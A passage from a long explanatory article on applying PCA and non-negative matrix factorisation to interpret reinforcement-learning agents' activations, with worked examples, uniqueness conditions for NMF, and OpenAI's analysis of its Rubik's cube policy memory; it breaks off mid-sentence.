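# PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation for interpreting trained agents

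## What is inside a trained agent, and why reduce its dimensions?

Principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) summarise a large table of numbers as a small set of patterns. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, apply these methods to numbers recorded inside a network and hope that a few of the patterns will mean something to a person. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the memory of a small network to follow how it changed as the network read a sentence word by word. Researchers now use the same methods to study agents, which are programs that have learned through reinforcement learning to act in a game, a simulation or a robot's body.

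### How an agent learns and acts

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online primer on the field's key concepts, describes it as a loop. At every time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the current state of the environment. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more total reward over a rollout, which is one recorded run in the environment. The designer specifies the reward but not how to earn it or what the agent should keep track of, so someone has to find out what it tracks after training.

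An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In modern agents, the policy is a neural network, called the policy network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, and outputs a single number, its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with every observation. In a game with a fixed set of moves, the last layer gives a probability for each move, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities.

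Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the reward they will collect from the present state on. In symbols,

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ],

where E stands for the average over the ways the run might continue under the current policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the coming rewards, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below one, that makes distant rewards count for less. The reward measures immediate success, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts the contrast, and the value measures performance in the long run. If the only reward is a single point for reaching an exit, the value is roughly the probability of getting there, marked down for delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual name for designs that learn both: actor-critic methods, with the policy as actor and the value function as critic. Often one network has two outputs, so that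 the same inner layers feed both. This is convenient for anyone studying the agent, because a sudden drop in the value marks a moment at which something in the observation counted as bad news.

### Layers that process images, and layers that remember

Agents that work from images usually have convolutional layers, which slide a set of small detectors across the image. Each detector is a channel. The activations form a three-dimensional block, with two dimensions for the position in the image and one for the channel. A layer with 32 channels on a 32 by 32 grid of positions has 32,768 units, and a high activation in one of them indicates that a particular detector responded at a particular place.

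A network of this kind responds only to the current observation, which is a handicap when that observation is incomplete, as it is for a robot in a maze. Murphy describes two common remedies. One is to feed the network the last few observations together, but this fails when the agent needs information from further back. The other is to use a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from one time step to the next and updates it as new observations arrive. This vector, called the recurrent state, summarises the past.

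The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a widely used recurrent design. Its recurrent state has two parts, a cell state c and a hidden state h, which it updates as follows:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and gₜ holds candidate new content. The vectors f, i and o are gates, with entries between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i sets how much new content is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state, which the rest of the network uses. An entry of the cell state can persist for many steps if its f stays near 1 and its i stays near 0.

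Recurrent states are an obvious place to look for what an agent has inferred about its surroundings. If an agent sees only the present observation and has no other memory, anything from the past that affects its next action must either be stored in the recurrent state or have left a trace in the world. OpenAI looked for such information in the recurrent state of the policy that manipulates a Rubik's cube with a robot hand.

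### From recordings to a matrix

To apply PCA or NMF, a researcher runs the agent, saves the activations of one layer, and arranges them in a matrix. For a recurrent state, the matrix has one row per time step and one column per unit. For example, 100 rollouts of 500 steps each, from an LSTM with 1,000 hidden units, give 50,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

For a convolutional layer, researchers usually make a row for every position in every image and a column for every channel. In the 32-channel layer above, each observation gives 1,024 rows, so 2,000 observations give about two million. This layout lets the analysis treat a coin on the left and a coin on the right as two instances of one pattern. It also discards location, so the researcher has to restore it afterwards, typically by drawing the result as a heat map over the image.

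Both methods ignore the order of the rows, so shuffling the time steps leaves the patterns unchanged. They are also limited to situations that occurred in the recorded rollouts. If a competent agent never falls into a pit, for example, the matrix has no rows showing its activations at the bottom of one.

The matrix entries can be attributions or gradients instead of activations. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that the choice depends on what one wants to know. Factorising activations summarises what the network detected. Factorising attributions, which score how much each activation contributed to a given output, summarises what produced that output. Factorising gradients, the rates at which the output would change if the activations did, helps show what would alter the behaviour.

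The reasons for compressing the matrix are mostly practical. Nobody can follow tens of thousands of units through a rollout, and Olah and colleagues found even hundreds of channels overwhelming to show to a user. They also give a reason to expect that compression can work: many channels rise and fall together and are best treated as one, while others barely respond. But every grouping discards information, some of which may be important.

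### Why look at directions instead of single units?

A layer with n units defines a space with n axes, one per unit, in which each activation vector is a point. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units: a list of n weights, v₁ to vₙ. To find how strongly an activation vector h points that way, one multiplies and adds:

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

A single unit corresponds to a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. PCA and NMF both return directions, but they use different criteria to choose them.

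An invented example shows why the special case may not be enough. Suppose that a key in view raises two units by 0.5 each, and that a door in view raises the first unit by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5. The first unit responds identically to keys and doors, so its value doesn't distinguish them. The sum of the two units is 1 for a key and 0 for a door, and the first minus the second is 0 for a key and 1 for a door. The network therefore represents the two concepts separately, but along directions that are diagonal to the axes of its individual units.

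Real networks often have units like the first one. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if it responds strongly to distinct concepts and changing it affects behaviour connected with each. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that networks encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share units. The survey adds that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough dimensions, so finding them does not prove superposition.

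The idea that concepts correspond to directions is an assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, and one type of recurrent network uses concentric layers to store the position of an item in a sequence. The weak version has a great deal of support, but a few successes are enough to make it true, so we can't rely on it for a new concept or a new network. Directions are a reasonable first thing to look for, but the search can miss concepts that are represented in other shapes.

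### Three questions about the same activations

Getting from "this pattern is in the activations" to "the agent is thinking about this" requires answering three separate questions. They are easy to skip, and each needs its own kind of method.

Decomposition methods such as PCA and NMF are used to find what varies in an agent's activations. They take only the activation matrix as input and return a few directions that account for much of the data.

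To find out what an observer can read from an agent's activations, researchers use a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to predict a chosen quantity. For example, a linear probe for whether a door is locked computes w · h + b from the activation vector h, with the weights w and the constant b fitted to recordings labelled "locked" or "unlocked". If the probe predicts well on new recordings, the activations contain that information, but the agent may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that networks encode some properties incidentally, so a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of what a network relies on. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also notes the concern that a complex probe may work out an answer that the network itself never does.

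*What does the agent use?* This takes an intervention: changing activations or weights and observing what happens to behaviour. One can remove a direction v from an activation vector by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it,

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, and let the network carry on from h′. One can also add a multiple of v, or paste in activations from a different situation. If the agent now walks up to the locked door and pushes, the removed information mattered. A null result is harder to read. As Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same behaviour by another route. A positive result has its own ambiguity, because one change can disturb several concepts at once.

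Decompositions, probes and interventions can give different results for the same agent, and all of them can be correct. For example, a warehouse robot might work under lighting that drifts between bright and dim all day, and choose its route using a small lamp that shows whether a door is locked. If the lighting shifts hundreds of activations by large amounts and the lamp shifts a handful slightly, a decomposition that prioritises large variation will put the lighting first. Probes will succeed for both. Interventions may show that the lamp determines the route and the lighting has no effect on it.

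A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, makes a related distinction between "features of the activations", which capture the activations' statistical structure, and "features of the model", which the network uses in its own computation. PCA and NMF directly find features of the activations. Some of these may also be features of the model, but testing that requires interventions. Researchers can combine the methods, as in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used directions from probes to intervene on a game-playing agent.

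### No labels, but no names either

Decomposition answers the weakest of these questions, but it is a useful place to start, mainly because it needs no labels. Barez and colleagues list the need for labels as the central weakness of supervised methods such as probes, which require labelled data for each concept and cannot discover new ones. Even a nearly right guess at the concept can mislead. Lee and colleagues recall a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces did rather poorly but probes for "mine" and "yours" were almost perfect, because the network represented the board relative to whose turn it was. When an agent's goals or habits are in doubt, the concept that matters may be one that nobody has thought to probe for.

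PCA and NMF can find such a concept, although both rely on assumptions about what a meaningful pattern looks like. They return each pattern as an unlabelled list of weights, with a score for every row of the matrix. A person has to look at the moments when the score is high, decide what they have in common, and name the pattern.

This step can go wrong. If an agent always walks towards the exit at the same speed, a direction that tracks the distance to the exit also tracks the time elapsed, and ordinary rollouts can't separate the two. Words are also coarse. Olah and colleagues describe an image classifier with several detectors for floppy ears, which seemed to differ in the droop, length and surroundings of the ear. The label "floppy ear" fits each detector but omits these differences. They add that a network may learn abstractions for which people have no word, and a person who must supply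 a name will then be tempted to use the nearest familiar one.

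## How do PCA and NMF find directions in activations?

PCA and NMF both approximate the activation matrix, here called X, by a product of two smaller matrices:

X ≈ WH

The researcher first chooses the number of patterns, k. Each of the k rows of H, which is unrelated to the hidden state h of an LSTM, is a direction with one weight per unit. The k columns of W hold the scores, which give the strength of each pattern at each time step. For 50,000 time steps, 1,000 units and ten patterns, W and H together contain 510,000 numbers, compared with 50 million in X.

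Infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product, so each method needs a rule for choosing among them. PCA subtracts the average from each column of X, then finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much variation they capture. NMF leaves X as it is and forbids negative numbers in W and H.

An invented example is small enough to work through by hand. A layer has three units, and an agent passes through four time steps:

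| Time step | In view | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | door | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | key and door | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | key, close up | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A key adds (2, 1, 0) to the activations, or twice that at close range, and a door adds (0, 1, 2). The researcher has only the last three columns and wants to recover the key and the door from them.

### PCA: directions of greatest variance

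PCA first centres the data by subtracting each unit's average over all time steps. The averages here are 2, 1.5 and 1, so the rows of the centred matrix X̃ are (0, −0.5, −1), (−2, −0.5, 1), (0, 0.5, 1) and (2, 0.5, −1).

The next step is to compute the covariance matrix,

S = X̃ᵀX̃ / (T − 1),

where T is the number of time steps and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the units. An entry off the diagonal is positive if two units tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. In the example, 3S has the rows (8, 2, −4), (2, 1, 0) and (−4, 0, 4). Units 1 and 3 have a negative covariance because the strongest key appears without a door and the door first appears without a key.

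PCA then looks for the direction along which the scores vary most. If v is a direction, its scores are X̃v and their variance is vᵀSv. Doubling v would quadruple that number without changing where v points, so PCA considers only vectors of length 1. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for maximising under a constraint. They maximise

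vᵀSv − λ(vᵀv − 1),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

Sv = λv.

A vector v that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of S, which means that multiplying it by S can change its length but not the line it lies on, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that λ is also the variance of the scores along v, so the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component has the most variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Scores on different components are uncorrelated.

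The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the units, so component j explains the share

λⱼ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ).

In the example, one eigenvalue of 3S is zero and the other two solve λ² − 13λ + 24 = 0, which gives 10.77 and 2.23. Dividing by 3 turns them into variances but leaves the shares unchanged. The first component is about (0.85, 0.17, −0.50) and explains 83% of the variance. The second is about (0.34, 0.55, 0.76) and explains the remaining 17%. The third explains none, because unit 2 always equals the average of units 1 and 3, so the data lie in a plane.

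Both components mix the key and the door. The first contrasts them, since adding a key raises its score by 1.87 and adding a door lowers it by 0.83. The second behaves more like a total, since a key raises its score by 1.23 and a door raises it by 2.08. At time step 3, with both objects in view, the first score is −0.41, close to the middle of its range, because the two contributions partly cancel. A researcher who looked only at the extremes of the first component would find a close-up key at one end and a lone door at the other, and might name it "key rather than door". That is a fair description of how the activations vary, but in this example the key and the door contribute independently, with no trade-off between them.

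The two components together still reproduce the data perfectly. More generally, Jolliffe and Cadima note that, of all q-dimensional subspaces, the one spanned by the first q components approximates the centred data with the smallest squared error. PCA therefore finds the right plane here, but it chooses the axes within that plane by variance, which has no particular connection to keys or doors.

The data don't determine every feature of a PCA plot. Multiplying a component by −1 gives an equally valid component, so the "high" and "low" ends of an axis can swap when different software runs the same analysis. If two components have equal eigenvalues, the data determine only the plane they span, and any perpendicular pair of directions in that plane is equally valid.

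The scale of the units matters more, because the first component leans towards units whose activations vary a lot. Dividing each centred unit by its standard deviation first makes all units count equally. In the example, this changes the first component to (0.71, 0.50, −0.50) and cuts its share of the variance from 83% to 67%. Jolliffe and Cadima recommend standardising when the variables have different units of measurement. Activations in one layer don't have that problem, but the researcher still has to decide whether a unit that barely varies should get the same weight as one that varies a lot.

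### NMF: patterns that only add

NMF looks for the W and H that minimise the squared error

‖X − WH‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)²,

subject to W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0, meaning that no entry of either matrix is negative. It does not centre the data, since centring would introduce negative numbers. In the example, two factors fit exactly:

H has the rows (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2).

W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0).

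The factors are the key and the door, and the scores give how much of each was in view.

Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, explains that standard linear algebra solves the unconstrained problem efficiently, but NMF is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. However, finding the best W is easy when H is fixed, and vice versa. Almost all NMF algorithms therefore start from a guess and improve the two matrices in turn.

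The best-known scheme comes from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000). It repeats two updates:

H ← H ⊙ (WᵀX) ⊘ (WᵀWH)

W ← W ⊙ (XHᵀ) ⊘ (WHHᵀ)

Here ⊙ and ⊘ are entry-by-entry multiplication and division. The numerator measures how well a pattern matches the data, and the denominator how well it matches the current reconstruction. The entry grows if the reconstruction contains too little of the pattern, because the ratio then exceeds 1, and shrinks if it contains too much. Entries stay non-negative because the updates only multiply and divide non-negative numbers.

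Suppose that H holds the key and the door, but the scores at time step 3 are set to 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 1. The reconstruction is then (4, 3, 2) instead of (2, 2, 2), with a squared error of 5. For the key, the numerator is (2, 2, 2) · (2, 1, 0) = 6 and the denominator is (4, 3, 2) · (2, 1, 0) = 11, so its score falls from 2 to 2 × 6/11 ≈ 1.09. For the door, the ratio is 6/7, so its score falls from 1 to about 0.86. This update reduces the squared error to about 0.12, but it also moves the door's score below its correct value of 1, so later updates have to raise it again.

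The rule is a form of gradient descent, which reduces an error by taking small steps downhill. The slope of half the squared error with respect to W is WHHᵀ − XHᵀ. An ordinary step subtracts a small multiple of this slope, which may make entries negative. Lee and Seung instead give each entry its own step size, W ⊘ (WHHᵀ), which turns the subtraction into the multiplication above. These steps aren't small, so a proof is needed that they don't raise the error. Lee and Seung's proof constructs a simpler, bowl-shaped function that lies on or above the error everywhere and touches it at the current point. The update moves to the bottom of this bowl, so it cannot raise the error.

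The updates never increase the error, but they may settle on a local optimum, a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Gillis notes that they may stop short of even that, because an entry that reaches zero stays there even when a larger value would reduce the error. The updates are also slow. In a comparison on face photographs and text documents, Gillis got the best results in the allotted time from hierarchical alternating least squares, which solves for one column at a time and replaces negative values with zero.

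### Why additive parts tend to result

PCA can include too much of one pattern and subtract the excess with another. Lee and Seung attribute its spread-out representations to such cancellations. NMF cannot subtract. At time step 2 of the example, unit 1 is inactive, so an exact fit requires a score of zero there for any factor that gives weight to unit 1. In an exact fit, a factor can contribute only when all its units are active, so NMF tends to group units that are active together.

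Gillis also gives a formal reason for the many zeros in typical NMF results. At any solution where the error has stopped improving, each entry of W and H must either be zero or have zero slope in the error with respect to that entry. Many entries would reduce the error further if they could go below zero, but the non-negativity constraint keeps them at zero. Zeros make a factor easier to read because a researcher can ignore the units that have no weight in it.

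The standard demonstration of NMF uses 2,429 small grey-scale photographs of faces. With 49 factors, NMF produces images of eyes, noses, moustaches and lips, and it reconstructs each face by adding some of them. But non-negativity alone does not guarantee that the factors will be parts. *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* notes that NMF produced global patterns rather than local ones on a different face database, and proposes explicit constraints on how sparse the factors are.

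### From face parts to groups of neurons

In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied NMF to the activations of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Its interface factorises a layer's activations on a single photograph, arranged as a matrix of positions by channels, and draws each factor's scores as a heat map. It also shows a synthetic image that strongly activates each factor's direction, so the viewer doesn't have to guess what the direction represents from a list of channel numbers.

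NMF suited the network because the network's layers end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The article acknowledges that the groups represent the activations less efficiently than unconstrained ones would, but says that, from experience, they "seem more independent and semantically meaningful". It reports no measurement of either quality.

The accompanying notebook uses Lucid, a software library for visualising neural networks, and produces six groups by default. One demonstration applies the six groups to a picture of a dog and a cat, and estimates how much each group contributed to the outputs "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Two groups each contributed an estimated 3.7 or so to the Labrador output and had small negative contributions to the cat output. Another demonstration uses five groups for a picture of flowers. The notebook does not derive either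 number of groups from the data.

These groups are specific to one image. According to the article, reusing them on another would not be effective, so each image needs its own factorisation. Researchers studying an agent usually want a single set of factors that applies to thousands of observations, so that a factor named on one rollout means the same on the next. They get this by stacking many observations into one matrix, although the factors then fit any particular observation less well. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes NMF as an established technique and applies it to a chess-playing network.

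### When does NMF have a single answer?

In the worked example, NMF recovers the key and the door because the data leave it no other choice. A small change removes that advantage. Add 1 to every activation, as if each unit had a constant background level, and the rows become (3, 2, 1), (1, 2, 3), (3, 3, 3) and (5, 3, 1). PCA is unaffected, since centring subtracts the extra 1 along with the rest of the average. For NMF, the key and the door still fit exactly, with every score raised by 0.5. But (1, 2, 3) and (5, 3, 1) now fit exactly too. For instance, the first row is

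(3, 2, 1) = 1/7 × (1, 2, 3) + 4/7 × (5, 3, 1).

Both solutions have zero error, and nothing in the objective favours one of them.

In every row, unit 2 is the average of units 1 and 3, so unit 1's share of the sum of units 1 and 3 fixes the row's direction. The key has a share of 1 and the door a share of 0. Any non-negative mixture of two factors has a share between theirs. The original rows have shares of 1, 0, ½ and 1, which cover both ends of the possible range, so the factors must have shares of 0 and 1. After the shift, the rows' shares run only from ¼ to 5/6, so the factors are no longer unique. Any factor with a share of at most ¼, together with any factor with a share of at least 5/6, reproduces the data.

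Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, state this as an exact criterion for two factors. The factorisation is unique if and only if each factor has a time step where only it is active and a unit where only it has nonzero weight. "Unique" here means that the factors can only be reordered or rescaled, for example by doubling a factor's weights and halving its scores. The original example meets this criterion because of time steps 1 and 2 and units 1 and 3. The shifted example fails because the key and the door are both present in some amount at every step.

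With more factors, a related condition is necessary for a unique factorisation but no longer sufficient. No factor may be active at every time step at which another is active, or use every unit that another uses. For example, if the agent never sees a door without a frame, NMF has no unique way to divide the activations between "door" and "frame". An example from Gillis, with rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), meets the condition but can be factorised exactly in more than one way. One factorisation uses three factors, each a pair of units, and builds the last row from half of each. Another uses the three single units. A researcher could therefore conclude either that the layer has three detectors spread over pairs of units or that it has three unrelated units.

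Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), explain geometrically why an NMF solution may not be unique. The non-negative mixtures of a set of factors form a cone with its tip at the origin. NMF has to find a cone that contains all the data and stays within the region where no activation is negative. If every activation is strictly positive, there is a gap between the data and the boundary of that region, and the cone can widen or narrow within it. In their example, which has as many factors as units, one solution is the axes and another tilts each axis slightly towards the middle.

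They also prove that the factorisation is unique for collections that meet three conditions. Each observation must be a sum of non-negative parts. Each part, in each of its possible states, must switch on a pixel that nothing else does. And the collection must include every combination of states. For an agent, the last two conditions mean that every concept has its own unit and that the rollouts show every combination of concepts. A trained agent that follows the same efficient route each time is unlikely to produce all those combinations, although a researcher who can edit the environment can come closer.

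Donoho and Stodden tested the theory on 256 drawings of a swimmer with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 combinations of limb and position. The torso, which appears in every drawing, violated the theory's conditions, and traces of it appeared in several of the limb factors. Similarly, if an agent's own character is visible in every frame, a factor for "enemy" might contain traces of the character even if the network doesn't link the two.

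Uniqueness also follows from less demanding conditions. One is separability of both matrices, which requires each factor to have a time step when it alone is active and a unit that belongs to it alone. Gillis and Rajkó call this rather strong and say that most data sets do not satisfy it. The "sufficiently scattered" condition is weaker. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that the score vectors must spread out enough to touch every wall of the non-negative region. This means each factor must be completely absent at some time steps while the others vary, which is easier to arrange than time steps when only one factor is active. However, checking the full condition is NP-hard. These theorems also assume an exact fit, which real activations rarely allow, so in practice they indicate what kind of data helps but do not guarantee a unique factorisation.

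Gillis and Rajkó prove conditions under which one factor in an NMF is unique even though others are not, and they provide an algorithm that checks for such cases. This may be enough for a researcher who cares about one particular factor.

Researchers often handle ambiguity by adding a preference, usually for sparsity, so that the algorithm picks the solution with the most zeros or the smallest entries. In the shifted example, the result depends on whether the preference applies to the weights or the scores. The key and the door each have one zero among their weights but none among their scores. The alternative factors (1, 2, 3) and (5, 3, 1) have no zeros among their weights but two among their scores, because each factor coincides with a recorded time step. A preference for sparse weights would therefore lead to the key and the door, while a preference for sparse scores could lead to other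 factors. Subtracting each unit's minimum doesn't reliably undo the shift either. Unit 2 has a minimum of 2 in the shifted data, so its values would become 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two factors could no longer fit the data exactly.

### How many factors, and from what starting point?

Keeping more components in PCA doesn't change the earlier ones, so the first three are the same whether one keeps three or thirty. Jolliffe and Cadima describe keeping enough components to explain 70% of the variance as a common but subjective choice, though people who want a plot often keep just two or three.

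In NMF, changing the number of factors can change every factor. With one factor, the best fit to the original example points along (0.81, 0.53, 0.24), a blend of key and door. With two, NMF replaces the blend with the key and the door. With three, it can split a correct factor, such as the key's (2, 1, 0), into (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which also fits perfectly. Because too few factors merge concepts and too many can split them, a statement such as "the network has a separate factor for keys" depends partly on how many factors the researcher chose.

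Gillis lists the usual ways to choose the number of factors: trying several numbers and keeping the one that works best for the purpose, checking how quickly the singular values of X (the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX) fall, or asking a subject expert how many factors to expect. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) proposes another method, based on how much the remaining error varies with the starting point. It also cautions that even when the number of factors equals the number of known classes in a data set, the factors may be unrelated to those classes.

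Error curves for PCA and NMF are only fairly compared when both use the same baseline. The single blended factor above reproduces 82% of the sum of squared activations, but explains only 41% of the variance around the mean, which is the baseline PCA uses. The first figure is higher because it includes the average activation, which centring would have removed. Even with the same baseline, NMF's constraint gives it a higher error than the unconstrained factorisation at a given number of factors, as *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) points out, although the two can tie in a case as tidy as the worked example.

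NMF also requires choosing a starting point, which PCA does not. The simplest option is to fill W and H with random numbers. Gillis describes alternatives that start from clusters in the data, from selected rows or columns, or from the patterns of an unconstrained factorisation. The last method splits each pattern into its positive and negative parts and starts from the larger one. A fixed starting rule makes the result reproducible, but most such rules don't guarantee that the result is close to the best one.

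Researchers commonly run NMF from several random starts and keep the solution with the lowest error, which helps when some runs get stuck in poor solutions. This does not resolve the ambiguity in the shifted example, where very different factors share the lowest possible error. Comparing the factors across runs is a more useful check. If a factor labelled "door" appears in only three of ten runs, and the other seven fit the data equally well without it, the data alone don't support the label. Agreement between runs is less conclusive, because runs that share a starting rule may all reach the same solution out of many equally good ones.

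### Activations that can be negative

Many quantities in an agent can be positive or negative. An LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, and its cell state can fall outside that range in either direction. Attributions, which researchers have also factorised with NMF, are negative wherever an activation lowered an output. PCA can be applied to such data directly, but to use NMF, researchers have to change either the data or the method.

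Adding a constant to make every value positive is the easiest change, but usually a bad one. Adding 1 to a hidden state turns every activation of 0 into 1, and this shift is why the worked example lost its unique answer. *Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values* (2023) presents two more careful methods from astronomy, Shift-NMF and Nearly-NMF. They are meant for data whose true values are non-negative but whose measured values can fall below zero because of zero-mean noise. A hidden unit's activation of −0.8 is truly negative, so these methods don't address the problem here.

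Another option is to split each unit into two columns, one for its positive part and one for its negative part:

x⁺ = max(x, 0), x⁻ = max(−x, 0).

Splitting each unit into its positive and negative parts turns 0.6 into (0.6, 0) and −0.6 into (0, 0.6). Zeros stay zero, and no information is lost, since x = x⁺ − x⁻. At least half the entries of the new matrix are zero. A unique factorisation calls for data with many zeros, but they do not guarantee one. The matrix also has twice as many columns, and NMF treats paired columns as unrelated. If a unit's two signs represent "door open" and "door locked", NMF may put them in different factors, and the researcher has to notice that they are opposites. A factor may also give weight to both halves of one unit, which describes a state in which the unit is positive and negative at once.

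Semi-NMF instead allows negative numbers in one of the two matrices. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) applies it to language models, with signed weights and non-negative scores. A factor can then lower some units' activations while raising others. Its score still ranges from zero, when the factor is absent, to high values when it is strongly present, which makes it easier to interpret than a PCA score, where positive and negative values both have meaning.

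Allowing negative weights makes the factorisation less determinate. Donoho and Stodden note that non-negative scores alone do not define a unique factorisation, since any cone that contains the data fits inside a wider one. Semi-NMF could return (3, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 3) for the original key-and-door data, because the key is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second, and the door has the reverse proportions. Wider pairs would fit just as well. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* narrows the choice by looking for features that involve few neurons, so here too the result depends on the researcher's added preference for sparsity.

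## What did OpenAI find in the memory of its Rubik's cube policy?

In October 2019, OpenAI presented a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. It also presented an NMF analysis of the controlling policy's memory, which was the recurrent state of an LSTM. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the system and covers the analysis in a short appendix. OpenAI's blog post of the same name (2019) describes the analysis for a general audience, with some differences.

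### How the hand learned to handle the cube

Kociemba's algorithm, a standard program, computed the moves that would solve the cube. The policy only controlled the five-fingered robot hand that carried them out, and it received the moves one at a time as subgoals. Each subgoal was either a flip, which brings a different face to the top, or a rotation, which turns the top face by 90 degrees. OpenAI had found the top face far easier to turn than the others, so the hand flipped the cube before turning any other face.

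Every 0.08 seconds, the policy received the current subgoal and noisy estimates of the fingertip and cube positions, then chose one of 11 movements for each of 20 joints. Its network had a layer of 2,048 ReLU units followed by an LSTM layer of 1,024 units. During training, the reward measured progress towards the subgoal, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube, but did not specify how the fingers should move.

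OpenAI trained the policy entirely in simulation, and no simulator reproduces a real hand exactly. It therefore used automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which trains the policy in a range of simulated worlds and widens the range as the policy improves. Training begins in a single world calibrated to the physical robot. For each adjustable quantity, such as the size of the cube or the strength of gravity, ADR stores a lower and an upper bound and usually draws values evenly from between them. In some episodes, it instead sets one quantity to one of its bounds. After 240 episodes at a given bound, ADR moves that bound outwards if the policy averaged at least 20 subgoals per episode, and back inwards if it averaged 10 or fewer. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

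The policy's inputs did not include these quantities. Akkaya and colleagues hypothesised that a network of limited size could not memorise a separate solution for every world, so it would have to learn to identify its current world from how the cube behaved and store the result in its recurrent state. They call this "emergent meta-learning", by which they mean learning about the dynamics of the environment, which engineers call online system identification.

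The often-quoted success rates come from ten trials on the physical hand, all with the same scramble. The best policy got far enough to solve a scramble of 15 face rotations in six trials, and one of 26 rotations in two. A further trial ended one subgoal short of the full sequence. The cube in these trials had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the success rate fell from 60% to 20% for 15 rotations and from 20% to zero for 26. Irpan (2019), in a commentary on the release, complained that the blog post did not make the role of the sensors clear, but thought OpenAI deserved more credit for its analysis of the policy's memory.

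### Six factors from two minutes of activity

For that analysis, OpenAI recorded one simulated rollout of 1,500 time steps (two minutes) in which the policy completed a series of flips and rotations. The published figure shows the cell states. OpenAI arranged them with one row per unit and one column per time step, which is the transpose of the matrix X used so far.

OpenAI first ordered the rows with one-dimensional t-SNE, a method that places items with similar data close together. Units that rose and fell together over the two minutes became neighbours, so their shared activity showed up as bands in the figure. The reordering makes the figure easier to read but does not change the NMF results.

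The technique came from *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* (Carter, Ha and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to a 500-cell LSTM that generated pen strokes. In that ordering, cells near one end responded to the direction and curvature of the stroke, and cells near the other end responded to lifting the pen. One of the pen-lifting cells seemed to predict that the pen was about to lift. To get a clearer ordering, Carter and colleagues flipped the sign of cells that were mostly negative and used a similarity measure that tolerated small delays, so that two cells that rose one step apart still counted as alike. Akkaya and colleagues write that they used similar tricks but do not list them.

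OpenAI then applied NMF with six factors. Each factor's 1,024 weights (a row of H) show which neurons belong to its group, and its 1,500 scores (a column of W) show when that group is active. A single factorisation can therefore produce both the groups of neurons in the appendix and the timeline of active groups in the blog post.

To display the groups, OpenAI gave each factor a colour and each neuron a mixture of the six colours. The proportions came from projecting the neuron's activity over the rollout onto each factor. If xⱼ is the activity of neuron j and wₖ is the column of scores for factor k, the projection is, up to scaling,

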